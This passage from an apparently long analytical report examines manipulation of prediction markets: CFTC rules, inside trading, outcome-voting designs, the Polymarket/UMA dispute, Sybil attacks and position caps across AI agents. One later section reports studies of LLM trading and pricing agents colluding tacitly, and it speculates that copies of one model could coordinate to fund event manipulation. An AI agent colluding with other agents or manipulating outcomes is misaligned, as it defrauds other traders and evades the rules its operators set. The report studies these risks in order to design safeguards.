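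The letter relied on existing law, which lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and requires it to watch for manipulation once trading begins. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*, the letter asked exchanges to improve their contract design, surveillance and compliance but created no new obligations. It therefore set no new position limit. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that the staff encouraged exchanges to share information with sports leagues and use official league data, particularly for higher-risk contracts.

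The CFTC's June 2026 proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, concerns the agency's power to prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest. The law allows such prohibitions if the contracts involve subjects such as war, terrorism or gaming. A prohibition on these grounds depends on the contract's subject, so reducing each trader's stake would not by itself make the contract acceptable.

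In September the staff issued an advisory on "mention markets", where people trade on what someone will say or do in public. The advisory covers contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person (*CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026). The staff presume that such contracts are open to manipulation and require stronger evidence from an exchange that wants to list one (Tupikova, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*, 2026).

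The September advisory therefore applies mainly before trading starts, while the surveillance emphasized in the March letter applies afterward. An exchange could still cite a position limit in its case for listing a mention market. To be convincing, it would have to explain why someone who loses nothing by saying the word would not say it for the amount the limit allows.

### Knowing the outcome and changing it

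People who control an event usually also know about it in advance, so it is easy to confuse trading on inside knowledge with manipulating the outcome. Suppose a teleprompter operator sees a speech an hour early, while contracts that pay $1 if the speaker says "inflation" cost $0.30. The word is in the script, so the operator puts the chance at 95% and buys 500 contracts for $150. They are worth $475 on average, for an expected profit of $325. The operator has traded on inside knowledge without changing the speech.

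Now suppose the word is missing from the speech and the operator adds it, which also raises the chance to 95%. This is outcome manipulation, but the trades and expected profit are the same as before, so an exchange that looks only at trading records cannot tell the two cases apart. To prove the manipulation, an investigator would need to compare drafts of the speech.

Trading on the script without changing it moves the price toward the right answer, though whoever sold the contracts at $0.30 loses money. If the operator adds a word, a higher price is accurate only because of the interference, and the audience hears a different speech. The CFTC recognized part of this conflict in its March request for comment. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* explains that informed traders can make prices more reliable but may also manipulate events or misuse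 information.

The agency's enforcement staff also treat the two separately. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the law firm Dechert's summary of the staff's February 2026 advisory, lists misusing confidential information in breach of a duty as one illegal practice and fraud and manipulation as another.

A cap can also deter manipulation without deterring inside trading. Suppose adding a word to the script creates a risk to the operator's job equivalent to losing $400. A limit of 500 contracts then prevents the manipulation, because the expected profit is only $325, but a limit of 1,000 does not. If reading the script is already part of the job and nobody checks employees' trades, trading on it adds no risk, so the operator gains from inside trading under any cap above zero.

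### Is there always a small enough cap?

Manipulation cannot raise a probability by more than 100 percentage points, so under the basic condition for profitable manipulation, the gain cannot exceed the total payout. Capping the payout at the cost of manipulation is therefore enough to make manipulation unprofitable, no matter how much control the person has over the event.

This argument is sound for one person with one account, a known cost of manipulation and no outside stake. It is a good reason to expect the $200 limit to deter a lone bettor from paying a pitcher $5,000. It does not help much when manipulation costs nothing. A speaker who doesn't care which of two words to use would choose the one that pays $5, and the only payout cap low enough to prevent this is zero, which is a ban on trading.

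Some people might even enjoy changing the outcome. A speaker who owns no contracts might still say a word because the audience is watching the market and will laugh, or because friends have bet on it. Clase's case raises a similar possibility, since the indictment alleges that he fixed pitches for two years before receiving any payment. The smallest win it lists for his pitches is $3,500, so it provides no evidence about whether he would have done the same for friends who could win only $200 each.

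A market also needs stakes large enough to attract traders. Few people will spend an hour checking the evidence for a possible profit of $5. Lowering the cap may therefore drive away informed traders before it deters someone who can change the outcome in a second.

Contracts that depend on many actions are safer because each action matters less. MLB made this point about most bets on players' performance, which take several events into account. Suppose each pitch is equally likely to be a ball or a strike. Fixing one pitch raises the chance of winning a bet on that pitch by 50 percentage points. If the bet is on whether at least 45 of a pitcher's 90 pitches will be balls, fixing one pitch raises the chance by only about 4 points. If the pitcher would lose as much by fixing a pitch in either case, the second contract can safely have a cap about 12 times as high. The pitcher could fix more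 pitches, but each deliberate ball would make his team more likely to lose and someone more likely to notice.

### Barring people or refusing the contract

Barring the people who control an event from betting on it caps their stakes at zero while letting everyone else trade larger amounts. A ban suits events where those people are easy to identify and the public benefits from a forecast. For example, an exchange could bar a company's directors from trading on whether the company will announce a merger. A ban also makes punishment easier, because an investigator only has to prove that a barred person traded, not that they changed the event. The threat of losing a career can deter someone whom a $200 limit would not.

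A person barred from trading can ask someone else to trade for them. Baseball's ban covered bets through friends, but Clase's friends still bet. It can also be hard to decide whom to bar. What is said in a speech may depend on the speaker, several writers, the teleprompter operator and a journalist whose question prompts a particular answer. Barring all of them removes well-informed traders, including many who would never interfere.

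If an exchange refuses to list a contract, nobody can hold a stake in it there, even under another name. Refusing is the best choice when one person can change the outcome without giving anything up and the forecast is of little use, as with a single pitch or most words in a speech. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had called for a ban on proposition bets, which include bets on pitches, before MLB and the sportsbooks agreed on a limit.

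MLB argued for keeping the bets because a regulated market provides "transparency and data access". If bettors moved to unlicensed sites, a league might never see records like those that exposed the June bets. The strength of this argument depends on how many bettors would move, which a trial ban on pitch-level bets could help measure.

Refusing to list any contract on one person's decisions would also rule out some useful forecasts. Businesses may want to know whether a president will veto a bill or a minister will resign. A speaker can usually add a word to a speech without consequence, but the consequences of a veto should matter far more to a president than a few hundred dollars. For a veto contract, it could be enough to ban the president's staff from trading and set a low cap on everyone else's stake. The September advisory allows for such differences by letting exchanges try to overcome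 the presumption against a contract on what someone will say or do.

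## Letting interested parties vote on the outcome: a mechanism with a budget limit

Before a prediction market can pay anyone, somebody has to declare whether the event happened. A trader who votes on that declaration can turn a losing bet into a winning one without affecting the event. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) describes a market that still lets traders vote. If no voter can bet more than a known budget, trading fees can pay for rewards that make an honest vote each voter's best choice, provided the other voters are honest too. In March 2025, voters on a Polymarket contract decided against the public evidence, under a system that lacked most of this design's protections.

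### Trading first, voting afterward

Traders deal with a market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. The price rises as traders buy and falls as they sell. The program may lose money, but its pricing formula limits the loss.

A trader who buys a contract at price *p* pays a fee of *f* × *p*. A trader can also bet against the event by selling a contract she doesn't own. She collects *p* now, owes the payout later, and pays a fee of *f* × (1 − *p*). In both cases, the fee is a fixed fraction *f* of the most she can lose on the contract. Closing a position is free.

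When trading ends, *m* voters look into what happened, and each reports yes or no without seeing the other reports. Each contract pays the share of yes votes, so it pays $0.60 if 60 of 100 voters say yes. The price therefore forecasts the vote rather than the event, but even a badly worded question gets a definite payout. One vote changes that payout by at most $1/*m*, whereas under an all-or-nothing rule a single vote can change it by the full dollar.

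The market also pays voters for agreeing. It pairs each voter with another at random and pays her nothing if their reports differ. If it paid the same for every match, a voter who found surprising evidence might still report the popular answer, because most others probably would. The payment for a match therefore has to depend on which answer the two voters gave.

Let *q*₁ be the chance that another voter found evidence for yes, as judged by a voter who also found evidence for yes. Let *q*₀ be that chance as judged by a voter who found evidence for no. Let *d* now stand for *q*₁ − *q*₀, which measures how strongly one voter's evidence predicts another's. Freeman and colleagues expect *d* to be close to 1 for who won a basketball championship and lower for whether a candidate lied in a televised debate. A voter receives *k*(1 − *c*) when she and her partner both say yes and *kc* when both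 say no, where *c* is the midpoint between *q*₁ and *q*₀ and the operator chooses *k*.

### The payment that keeps a voter honest

Suppose a voter holds *n* contracts that gain from yes votes, but she finds evidence for no. A false yes vote adds 1/*m* to the payout of each contract, so it is worth *n*/*m* to her. It also changes the payment she can expect for agreement:

- An honest no brings (1 − *q*₀) × *kc*.
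- A false yes brings *q*₀ × *k*(1 − *c*).

The difference is *k*(*c* − *q*₀), which equals *kd*/2. She does best to vote honestly if this loss is at least as large as the gain of *n*/*m*. A voter who has bet against the event and finds evidence for yes faces the same comparison, so the condition depends only on the size of the position, |*n*|:

*k* ≥ 2|*n*| / (*md*).

Suppose the software company from the earlier example asks five voters whether its project finished late, and one of them is the agent with 1,000 contracts. If the evidence is clear enough for *d* to be 1, a false vote adds 20 cents to each contract, or $200 in all. The company has to set *k* at $400, so that a false vote also costs the agent $200 in lost payments.

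This payment rule uses the midpoint between *q*₁ and *q*₀, while an older version used the voters' shared prior estimate, which here is the closing market price. In an example from Freeman and colleagues about which candidate leads in the polls, the price is 0.89, *q*₁ is at most 0.90 and *q*₀ could be about 0.10. Under the older rule, honesty would be worth 0.79*k* to a voter who found evidence for no, but only 0.01*k* to one who found evidence for yes. Using the midpoint makes it worth 0.40*k* to both. However, to calculate the midpoint, the operator needs good estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀ for every question.

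### How a budget becomes a fee

The condition on *k* is useful only if the operator knows how many contracts a voter might hold. Let *B* be the most any voter can lose on contracts, not counting fees. A cap on losses does not by itself cap the number of contracts, but here the fee puts a floor under the price. At a price of *f*/(1 + *f*), someone who sells a contract short pays the entire price back as a fee. Nobody would accept that deal, so the price never falls further, and a budget of *B* buys at most

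|*n*| = *B*(1 + *f*) / *f*.

With a fee of 5%, the floor is about 4.8 cents and $100 buys no more than 2,100 contracts.

The operator pays each of *m* voters at most *k*. Multiplying the smallest safe *k* by *m* gives a total of 2|*n*|/*d*, which does not depend on *m*, so adding voters does not reduce the total needed to keep them honest. Doubling the number of voters halves the effect of a false vote, so the operator can halve each payment, but it then has twice as many payments to make.

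Let *M* be the sum of the most that each trader could lose. The fees bring in *fM*, so the market can finance the payments itself if

*fM* ≥ 2*B*(1 + *f*) / (*fd*).

If *M* is $1 million, *B* is $1,000 and *d* is 1, the fee has to be about 4.6%. At that fee, a voter can hold up to about 22,900 contracts, and the market raises about $45,700. With 100 voters, *k* is $457, and a voter who holds the maximum gains $229 in the market by voting falsely but loses $229 in payments. With ten voters, the gain and the loss are both ten times as large.

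| Largest voter's budget as a share of *M* | Fee if *d* = 1 | Fee if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

These fees are based on the cautious assumptions that a voter spends her whole budget at the lowest possible price and that every voter receives the full *k*. When *d* is 1, an honest voter receives half of *k*, so a 3.2% fee would be enough in the $1 million market.

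Freeman and colleagues also consider a market in which each trader can buy only once, so a large purchase drives up its own price. They find that a fee below 5% can be enough even if one voter supplies 2% of the money. But their traders are anonymous, so a trader with a second account can buy twice. An operator that cannot link accounts should therefore rely on the higher fees.

### Ten accounts, or several votes

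If the operator applies the $1,000 limit to each account, one party with ten accounts has a budget of $10,000, or 1% of *M*. The fee needed for honest voting then rises from 4.6% to about 15%. If the operator doesn't know about the accounts and keeps the fee at 4.6%, the party can hold about 229,000 contracts. With one of the 100 votes, it gains about $2,290 by voting falsely and loses $229.

Controlling several votes is even worse, because the proof assumes that all other voters are truthful. A party that controlled every vote would lose nothing by lying. Suppose instead that *d* is 1 and one party casts 50 of the 100 votes. When it votes falsely, about half of its votes are paired with its own false votes and still earn the payment for agreement. Lying then costs about half as much per vote, so *k* has to double to offset the same number of contracts.

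Freeman and colleagues try to keep such a party out by using a small set of voters whose identities the operator can verify. They also suggest assigning voters to a market only after trading ends, so that nobody can build a position in a market knowing that they will judge it. Without this step, they concede, a voter confident of controlling the result could raise a very large budget relative to a small market. They also acknowledge that voters might all settle on the same answer regardless of the evidence, which can pay them more than honest voting.

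### When two traders split the profit

In the model by Chakraborty and Das, two traders who also decide the outcome can cooperate without speaking. The model has no payment for matching evidence and no budget limit. The contract pays the average of their two votes, which is $0, $0.50 or $1. The first trader always trades, but the second might not, in which case he votes honestly.

Suppose the market pays each trader for improving the forecast under the squared-error rule, with a maximum score of $100. The first trader moves the price from $0.50 to $0.75. If the second trader takes part, he can move it to $1, and both then vote yes. The first trader earns $18.75 and the second earns $6.25, whichever outcome their evidence supported.

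She stops at $0.75 to keep his cooperation. If she moved the price to $0.80, he would earn only $4 by joining her. He could earn $9 by moving the price back to $0.50 and voting no, which would make $0.50 the correct price.

The first trader leaves this profit for the second when the second is likely enough to trade. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that his evidence favors yes, a chance of just under 5% that he will trade is enough. If he is less likely to trade than that, she does better by predicting his honest vote, and her price then reveals what she knows. When she plans to split the profit, her price reveals only which way she thinks his evidence leans.

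The payments designed by Freeman and colleagues might not prevent this. Both traders vote the same way, so both would also collect the payment for agreement. A budget limit would shrink the profit they share, but each could still expect the other to vote yes.

### The vote on the Ukraine minerals deal

Polymarket settles disputed contracts through UMA, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the result. In March 2025, about $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The price implied a 9% chance on March 24 and 100% a day later, although there was no official agreement, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). Someone had proposed yes as the result and someone else had disputed it, so the token holders voted, and they chose yes.

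Under UMA's rules, anyone could propose a result by posting a $750 bond. A proposal stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, and people challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). After a challenge, token holders submit secret votes and later reveal them. Those who vote against the final result lose some of their tokens.

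The system differed from the one that Freeman and colleagues analyzed in almost every respect that their proof relies on.

| | Freeman and colleagues | Polymarket and UMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Verified people, ideally assigned after trading ends | Any token holder who chooses to |
| Weight of a vote | Equal | Proportional to tokens |
| Payout of a contract | Share of yes votes | $1 or nothing |
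| Reward | For agreeing with a random voter, scaled to favor honesty | For agreeing with the final result |
| Limit on voters' bets | Budget *B* | None |

Suspicion fell on one large token holder. The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* says the holder had roughly 25% of the voting power and "allegedly" forced the result. An early news report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, names a single account, BornTooLate.eth, with about 1.3 million tokens. The 25% may also include tokens in other accounts.

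UMA's threshold is 65%, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), so many other tokens must have backed yes besides the quarter of the votes in question. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* reports an explanation from a user of the social network X. By this account, Polymarket announced only after the secret votes were in that the contract was not ready to settle. Large holders who had already voted yes then revealed their votes to avoid a penalty. If so, the cause was negligence rather than an attack. Either way, UMA's penalties gave voters a reason to side with the expected winner even when the evidence pointed the other way.

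The holder's motive is unclear from the money at stake. The contract's largest winner made just over $55,000, and its largest loser lost about $73,000. No published evidence shows that the holder was the largest winner. At $0.09 a contract, a bet of about $5,400 could have won $55,000, so a modest cap on spending would not have prevented a win of that size. The tokens in BornTooLate.eth would have cost more than $2 million to buy. The holder still owned them after the vote, but a 3% fall in their price would have wiped out a $55,000 profit.

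UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the token would become worthless if the system were manipulated, so voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what a voter can gain from a particular contract, and that it does not compensate the traders who were cheated. A large holder also bears only part of the loss, since the price falls for every other holder too.

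If the contract had paid the share of yes votes, someone with 25% of the votes could have moved the payout by at most 25 cents. On 60,000 contracts, that is $15,000, compared with up to $60,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. Liu and colleagues leave this design out of their comparison because existing platforms settle contracts as yes or no.

### What Polymarket changed

Polymarket admitted that the contract had settled too soon and against its own clarification. It promised clearer rules but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". UMA's page *What Are Prediction Market Clarifications* states that its voters have never gone against a clarification. The Ukraine vote is a counterexample, unless that claim excludes clarifications that arrive after the secret votes.

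In August 2025, Polymarket contracts began using a revised system called the Managed Optimistic Oracle. A few addresses now propose most results. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that one address made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November. From September to November, the first proposal matched the final result in more than 99.7% of settled cases. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied arose from proposals made too early, as in the Ukraine case. Better proposals should therefore lead to fewer votes, but they don't affect who votes on the remaining disputes.

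Those voters often have bets on the outcome. Barron's (2026) drew a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the result, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal review found more than 300 disputes in which voters had open positions, according to the newsletter Briefs.

Someone who has studied a question may honestly bet and vote the same way, so a match between the two doesn't prove that the vote was dishonest. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports a similar defense from a member whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of manipulation. He argued that voters without a conflict of interest would know less. Researchers could test this by comparing how voters with bets and voters without them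 voted on questions that later evidence settled beyond doubt.

Concentrated voting power makes coordination easier. In *SoK*, a survey of such markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) found that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute. Barron's describes a contract whose price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced a yes vote in an online chat. Such an announcement can signal to other large holders which side to join, much as the first trader's price does in Chakraborty and Das's model.

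The sums in dispute have also grown. In June 2026 traders were disputing a $345 million market on peace with Iran, because an interim agreement might not satisfy a contract that required a "permanent" one (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Careful voters can reach different answers about such wording, so *d* is low and honest voting costs more to secure. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling contracts is open to manipulation. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Polymarket was testing a new version of its software with interchangeable settlement systems, which could make it easier to use alternatives to UMA votes.

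### Putting the voters' own money at risk

Liu and colleagues propose raising the cost of a false vote instead of limiting what voters can bet. Voters would put up tokens that a trusted reviewer could confiscate after a false vote. If a wrong result could be worth $650,000 and 65% of the votes decides a dispute, voters must together put up at least $1 million. Any group able to force the wrong result then has at least $650,000 to lose. Voters can pledge the same tokens in several disputes, but the protocol checks that their combined obligations don't exceed what they own.

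The researchers applied this standard to 3,029 disputed Polymarket contracts, using the money still bet on each as an estimate of the possible gain. In 24 cases, all of the UMA voters' tokens combined would have been too few to meet the standard. The other contracts were not necessarily safe, because UMA doesn't confiscate tokens from a dishonest majority that wins.

Under the proposal, rewards only have to cover the effort of checking the evidence, because the threat of confiscation deters lying. The researchers estimate that less than $500 per contract would be enough for 99% of the contracts that meet the standard. Freeman and colleagues' method sets aside about $45,700 in the $1 million example, because it has to offer voters more than they could win by lying. The proof for the cheaper method assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated vote and that the reviewer always punishes the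 right voters, so a reviewer with a secret bet could defeat the method.

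## Copies and coordinated accounts: applying one limit to many agents

Under a cap of 500 contracts per agent, an owner who wants 1,000 can start a second copy of the agent. Copying takes seconds, and the copy has all the original's skills. The cap therefore has to apply to something harder to multiply than software, such as a person, a company or the whole market.

### One party with many names

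In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about networks where strangers' computers store one another's files. Keeping a file on five computers protects it from one hostile machine, unless all five are the same machine under different names. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

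One substitute for an authority is to give newcomers a task that a single party could not do, such as solving many computational puzzles within a time limit. But a party with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants. The tests must also be simultaneous, or a party can reuse the same computers to pass under any number of names.

Both results apply to tests that use money. At $0.50 each, 500 contracts cost $250. If an exchange only checks that each new account contains $250 when it opens, one trader can move the same $250 through any number of accounts. Full collateral is a better test because it locks up money in every account until the contracts settle, so 100 accounts with 500 contracts each need $25,000 at once. But this stops only manipulators who don't have $25,000, and at a price of $0.05 they need just $2,500.

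Existing members could instead vouch for newcomers, much as AI agents might rate one another in an online marketplace. If 20 recommendations are enough, a party that already has 20 accepted identities can create an unlimited number. Even a party that has the resources for only one identity at a time can get several accepted if members check newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it could show a different identity to each group of 20 and end up with 50.

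The remaining option is a trusted authority that gives each party only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### False names in auctions

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied the same problem in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*. A combinatorial auction lets people bid on bundles of goods. The well-known Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each winner the amount by which her presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. Anyone who uses only one name therefore does best by bidding honestly.

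Suppose two goods are for sale, and a rival offers $80 for the pair and nothing for either alone. Another bidder values each good at $60. If she bids under one name, she wins both and pays $80, the value the rival loses. If she bids $60 for one good under her own name and $60 for the other under a false name, each name pays only $20, because the remaining bidders, including her other name, get $60 of value when that name takes part and could get $80 if it didn't. She pays $40 in total instead of $80.

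Bidding under false names can also give the goods to the wrong bidder. If she values each good at $30, the rival should win. But if each of her names bids $80, both names win and neither pays anything, because the other bidders' winning bids would still total $80 if either name were removed.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that when an auctioneer can't check identities, no combinatorial auction can guarantee all three of these properties: bidders gain nothing by using false names, the goods go to the bidders who value them most, and honest bidders are never worse off for taking part.

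Position rules can fail in the same way. Zhang suggests a tax on futures that rises with the square of a position, so a trader who spreads a position evenly over ten accounts cuts the total tax by 90%. Splitting a position does not change a flat tax per contract, but a flat tax deters manipulation only if it is as large as the gain. In the software example, it would have to be 30 cents on a $1 contract, which would also end most honest trading.

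### The break-even number of accounts

Let *g* be what each account gains from a manipulation, *i* the cost of an identity, and *C* the total cost of manipulating, which the party pays only once. With *n* accounts, its profit is

*n* × (*g* − *i*) − *C*,

so splitting pays once *n* exceeds *C* / (*g* − *i*).

Suppose the software company improves its controls, so that delaying the project costs $20,000 instead of $200 but still raises the chance of a late finish by 30 percentage points. An account with 500 contracts gains $150, or $140 after subtracting the cost of an identity if each one costs $10. The party then needs at least 143 accounts to make a profit, and with 200 accounts it makes $8,000.

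If an identity costs at least as much as each account can gain, adding accounts can't make manipulation profitable. The exchange could reach that point by charging $140 to open an account, but the fee would turn away honest traders who expected to earn less. When identities are cheap, a cap has to be very low to work by itself. The exchange could lower it to 33 contracts, which gain $9.90, but an honest trader could then invest only $16.50 at a price of $0.50.

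The formula assumes that the hundredth account can buy at the same price as the first. If each additional account instead raises the average price everyone pays by a twentieth of a cent, every account gains 25 cents less for each account in the scheme. The scheme then earns the most with 280 accounts, which raise the average price by 14 cents and gain $80 each. After the cost of identities, they earn $19,600 together, so the manipulation is not profitable. In a market with more traders on the other side, the same purchases would move the price less and the scheme might be profitable.

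Detection can do more than an identity fee if one discovery exposes the rest. Suppose the exchange has a 1% chance of catching each account, independently of the others, and cancels all the winnings if it catches any. With 143 accounts, the party escapes detection 24% of the time. Its expected winnings are highest with roughly 100 accounts, at about $5,500, far below the $20,000 cost. But if the chance of catching each account is only 0.1%, a scheme with 200 accounts makes money on average. Copies of an agent may be easier to catch than people because they tend to trade alike, though an owner who knows this can make them behave differently.

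### Four reasons agents end up on the same side

The calculation treats all the accounts as belonging to one party. Agents with different owners can also take the same side, and rules based on ownership or agreement cover only some of these cases.

| Situation | Rule based on ownership or control | Rule based on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One owner runs many accounts | Applies if the exchange can trace the owner | Not needed |
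| Agents with different owners agree to cooperate | Does not apply | Applies if someone can prove the agreement |
| Agents with different owners learn to cooperate without agreeing | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Copies with different owners take the same side because they share a model | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The aggregation rule for US futures covers common ownership, control, and express or implied agreements. Agreements between AI agents are often easy to prove because the agents write them down, as the price-fixing agents in Vending-Bench Arena did in their emails. But an owner can avoid the rule by not reading the messages, unless the law treats an agent's agreement as its owner's.

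The futures rule on accounts with substantially identical strategies does not cover strangers who rent the same model, because no single trader holds or controls their accounts. The model's developer doesn't choose the bets or collect the winnings, though a regulator could argue that the developer controls all the trades. But applying one 500-contract limit to all of a popular model's users would exclude nearly everyone who wanted to use it.

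### Experiments on learned cooperation

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two pricing agents built on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. In each round, both agents set a price, saw the results and wrote notes for their next turn. They could not message each other, and their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of colluding.

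In the standard version of this market, a product costs $1 to make. Two sellers who each maximize their profit from a single round would charge about $1.47, the competitive price, and a cartel would charge about $1.92. The agents settled above the competitive price. When their instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, they charged less but still stayed above it. The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war helped keep prices high.

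In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar pattern among simulated financial traders who have private information and learn by trial and error which orders make money. The traders cannot communicate, yet they learn to trade less than they would if they were competing, which keeps the price further from the asset's true value and raises their profits.

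The cooperation arises in two ways. If there is little random trading, the algorithms can tell from the price when one of them has traded too heavily, and the others learn to punish it by trading heavily themselves. If there is a lot of random trading, punishment is impractical, but the algorithms can all make the same learning error. An algorithm that tries a large order and has bad luck may stop trying large orders before it learns that they are profitable on average. If every algorithm does this, they all trade cautiously. The second case resembles that of copies that share a model.

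A cap would not correct either kind of cooperation, because the traders profit by buying less. Suppose two traders know that a contract is worth 20 cents more than its price, and every 100 contracts they buy raise the price they both pay by one cent. If they compete, each buys about 667 contracts and earns $44, and the price rises by 13 cents, two-thirds of the way to the correct value. If they cooperate, each buys 500 and earns $50, and the price rises by only 10 cents. A cap of 500 contracts per trader would make competing traders buy the same number as cooperating ones.

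In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers continuously post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though the models differed in how willing they were to collude. Pressure from authority figures also affected their behavior.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways to prevent collusion among agents that choose how much to produce. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of the 90 runs without any rules. A written prohibition in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. With a system that monitored the agents and applied published penalties, the rate fell to 5.6%. This suggests that an exchange should rely on penalties for collusive conduct rather than instructions not to collude. If the penalties depend on what the agents did,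 the exchange does not need to prove that they agreed to collude.

All four experiments concern prices or output. None gave agents with capped stakes a chance to change an event and profit from the result, so whether such agents would learn to manipulate outcomes remains untested.

### Copies that reason alike

Suppose 200 people each own an agent, and each agent holds 500 contracts on a late finish. Causing a delay costs $20,000, or $100 per agent, and would earn each agent $150. But one agent's $100 raises the chance of a late finish by only about 0.15 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents to that agent. An agent that considers only the effect of its own contribution will therefore leave the others to pay, and if they all do this, none of them funds the delay.

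The protection weakens if the agents are copies of one model. A copy may reason that the others face the same decision and will decide as it does, so either all 200 pay or none does. On that view, paying earns $50. The agents can reach this conclusion without communicating or making an agreement, but each has to know or guess that the others exist.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is correct. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen, including what similar agents will do. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on such problems and found that the more capable models tended to favor the evidential answer. The models answered questions but did not spend money, so the result shows only that some of them are inclined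 to reason this way.

Copies can distort a price without any intention to cooperate, even when every owner is well under the cap. If agents running on one model share an error, they move the price as much as a single trader with their combined money would, according to the simplified formula from *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. Using different models may help only partly, because different models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

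### Tying agents to a responsible owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, together with information about the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company. This link matters more than the identifier for enforcing a cap, because 143 copies with 143 valid identifiers get 143 allowances unless the exchange can see that they share an owner.

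Once the exchange can link agents to their owner, it can set one limit of 500 contracts for all of that owner's agents. The agents then need a shared record of how much of the limit remains, and each must reserve its part before placing an order. Otherwise, two agents could both use the last 100 contracts. The owner loses information if the agents have studied the question separately, because 50 well-informed agents together can bet no more than one agent could alone.

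A responsible owner may also be able to pay fines that an agent with a small budget could not. But people can run openly available models on their own computers without any identifier, or let an agent trade through an account that appears to belong to a human. An exchange therefore has to identify the owner of every account, whether or not software seems to be running it.

### The November 2026 reporting rule

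US regulators have moved in this direction. The CFTC announced a final rule on November 23, 2026 on reporting data about certain fully collateralized event contracts, according to the press release in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). According to *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), exchanges will have to submit a customer file by 9 a.m. each day with every trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer. The file also names anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest.

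The rule takes effect in stages. Reporting moves to the system used for futures on January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). Exchanges must then publish data on trades and report how each contract settled. Position reporting starts no earlier than July 26, 2027, according to Gayed. The identity files are due 12 months after the rule's official publication, which implies late November 2027.

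Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, a law firm's account of the July 2026 proposal, reports that the CFTC wanted the identity data to detect insider trading and trades that people make with themselves, and to watch several exchanges that list similar contracts. The last purpose is the most useful for caps because an exchange sees only its own customers, while the CFTC could add up one person's positions across all the exchanges it regulates.

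The identity files are also likely to matter more than reports on large positions. The July proposal set the reporting level for large traders at 125,000 contracts, to leave out most retail traders. Even combined, the 143 accounts in the earlier example would fall below that level, with 71,500 contracts. With the identity files, an investigator could notice a shared address or phone number, or find that a dozen people betting on a product's release date work for the company that makes it.

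The rule collects information but does not itself combine accounts or cap them. Gayed's list of the items in the customer file includes nothing about whether an AI agent runs the account or which model it uses. Because of the 10% threshold, an account with eleven equal backers need not name any of them. The files will cover only exchanges the CFTC supervises, so a trader's total will still omit bets on offshore exchanges.

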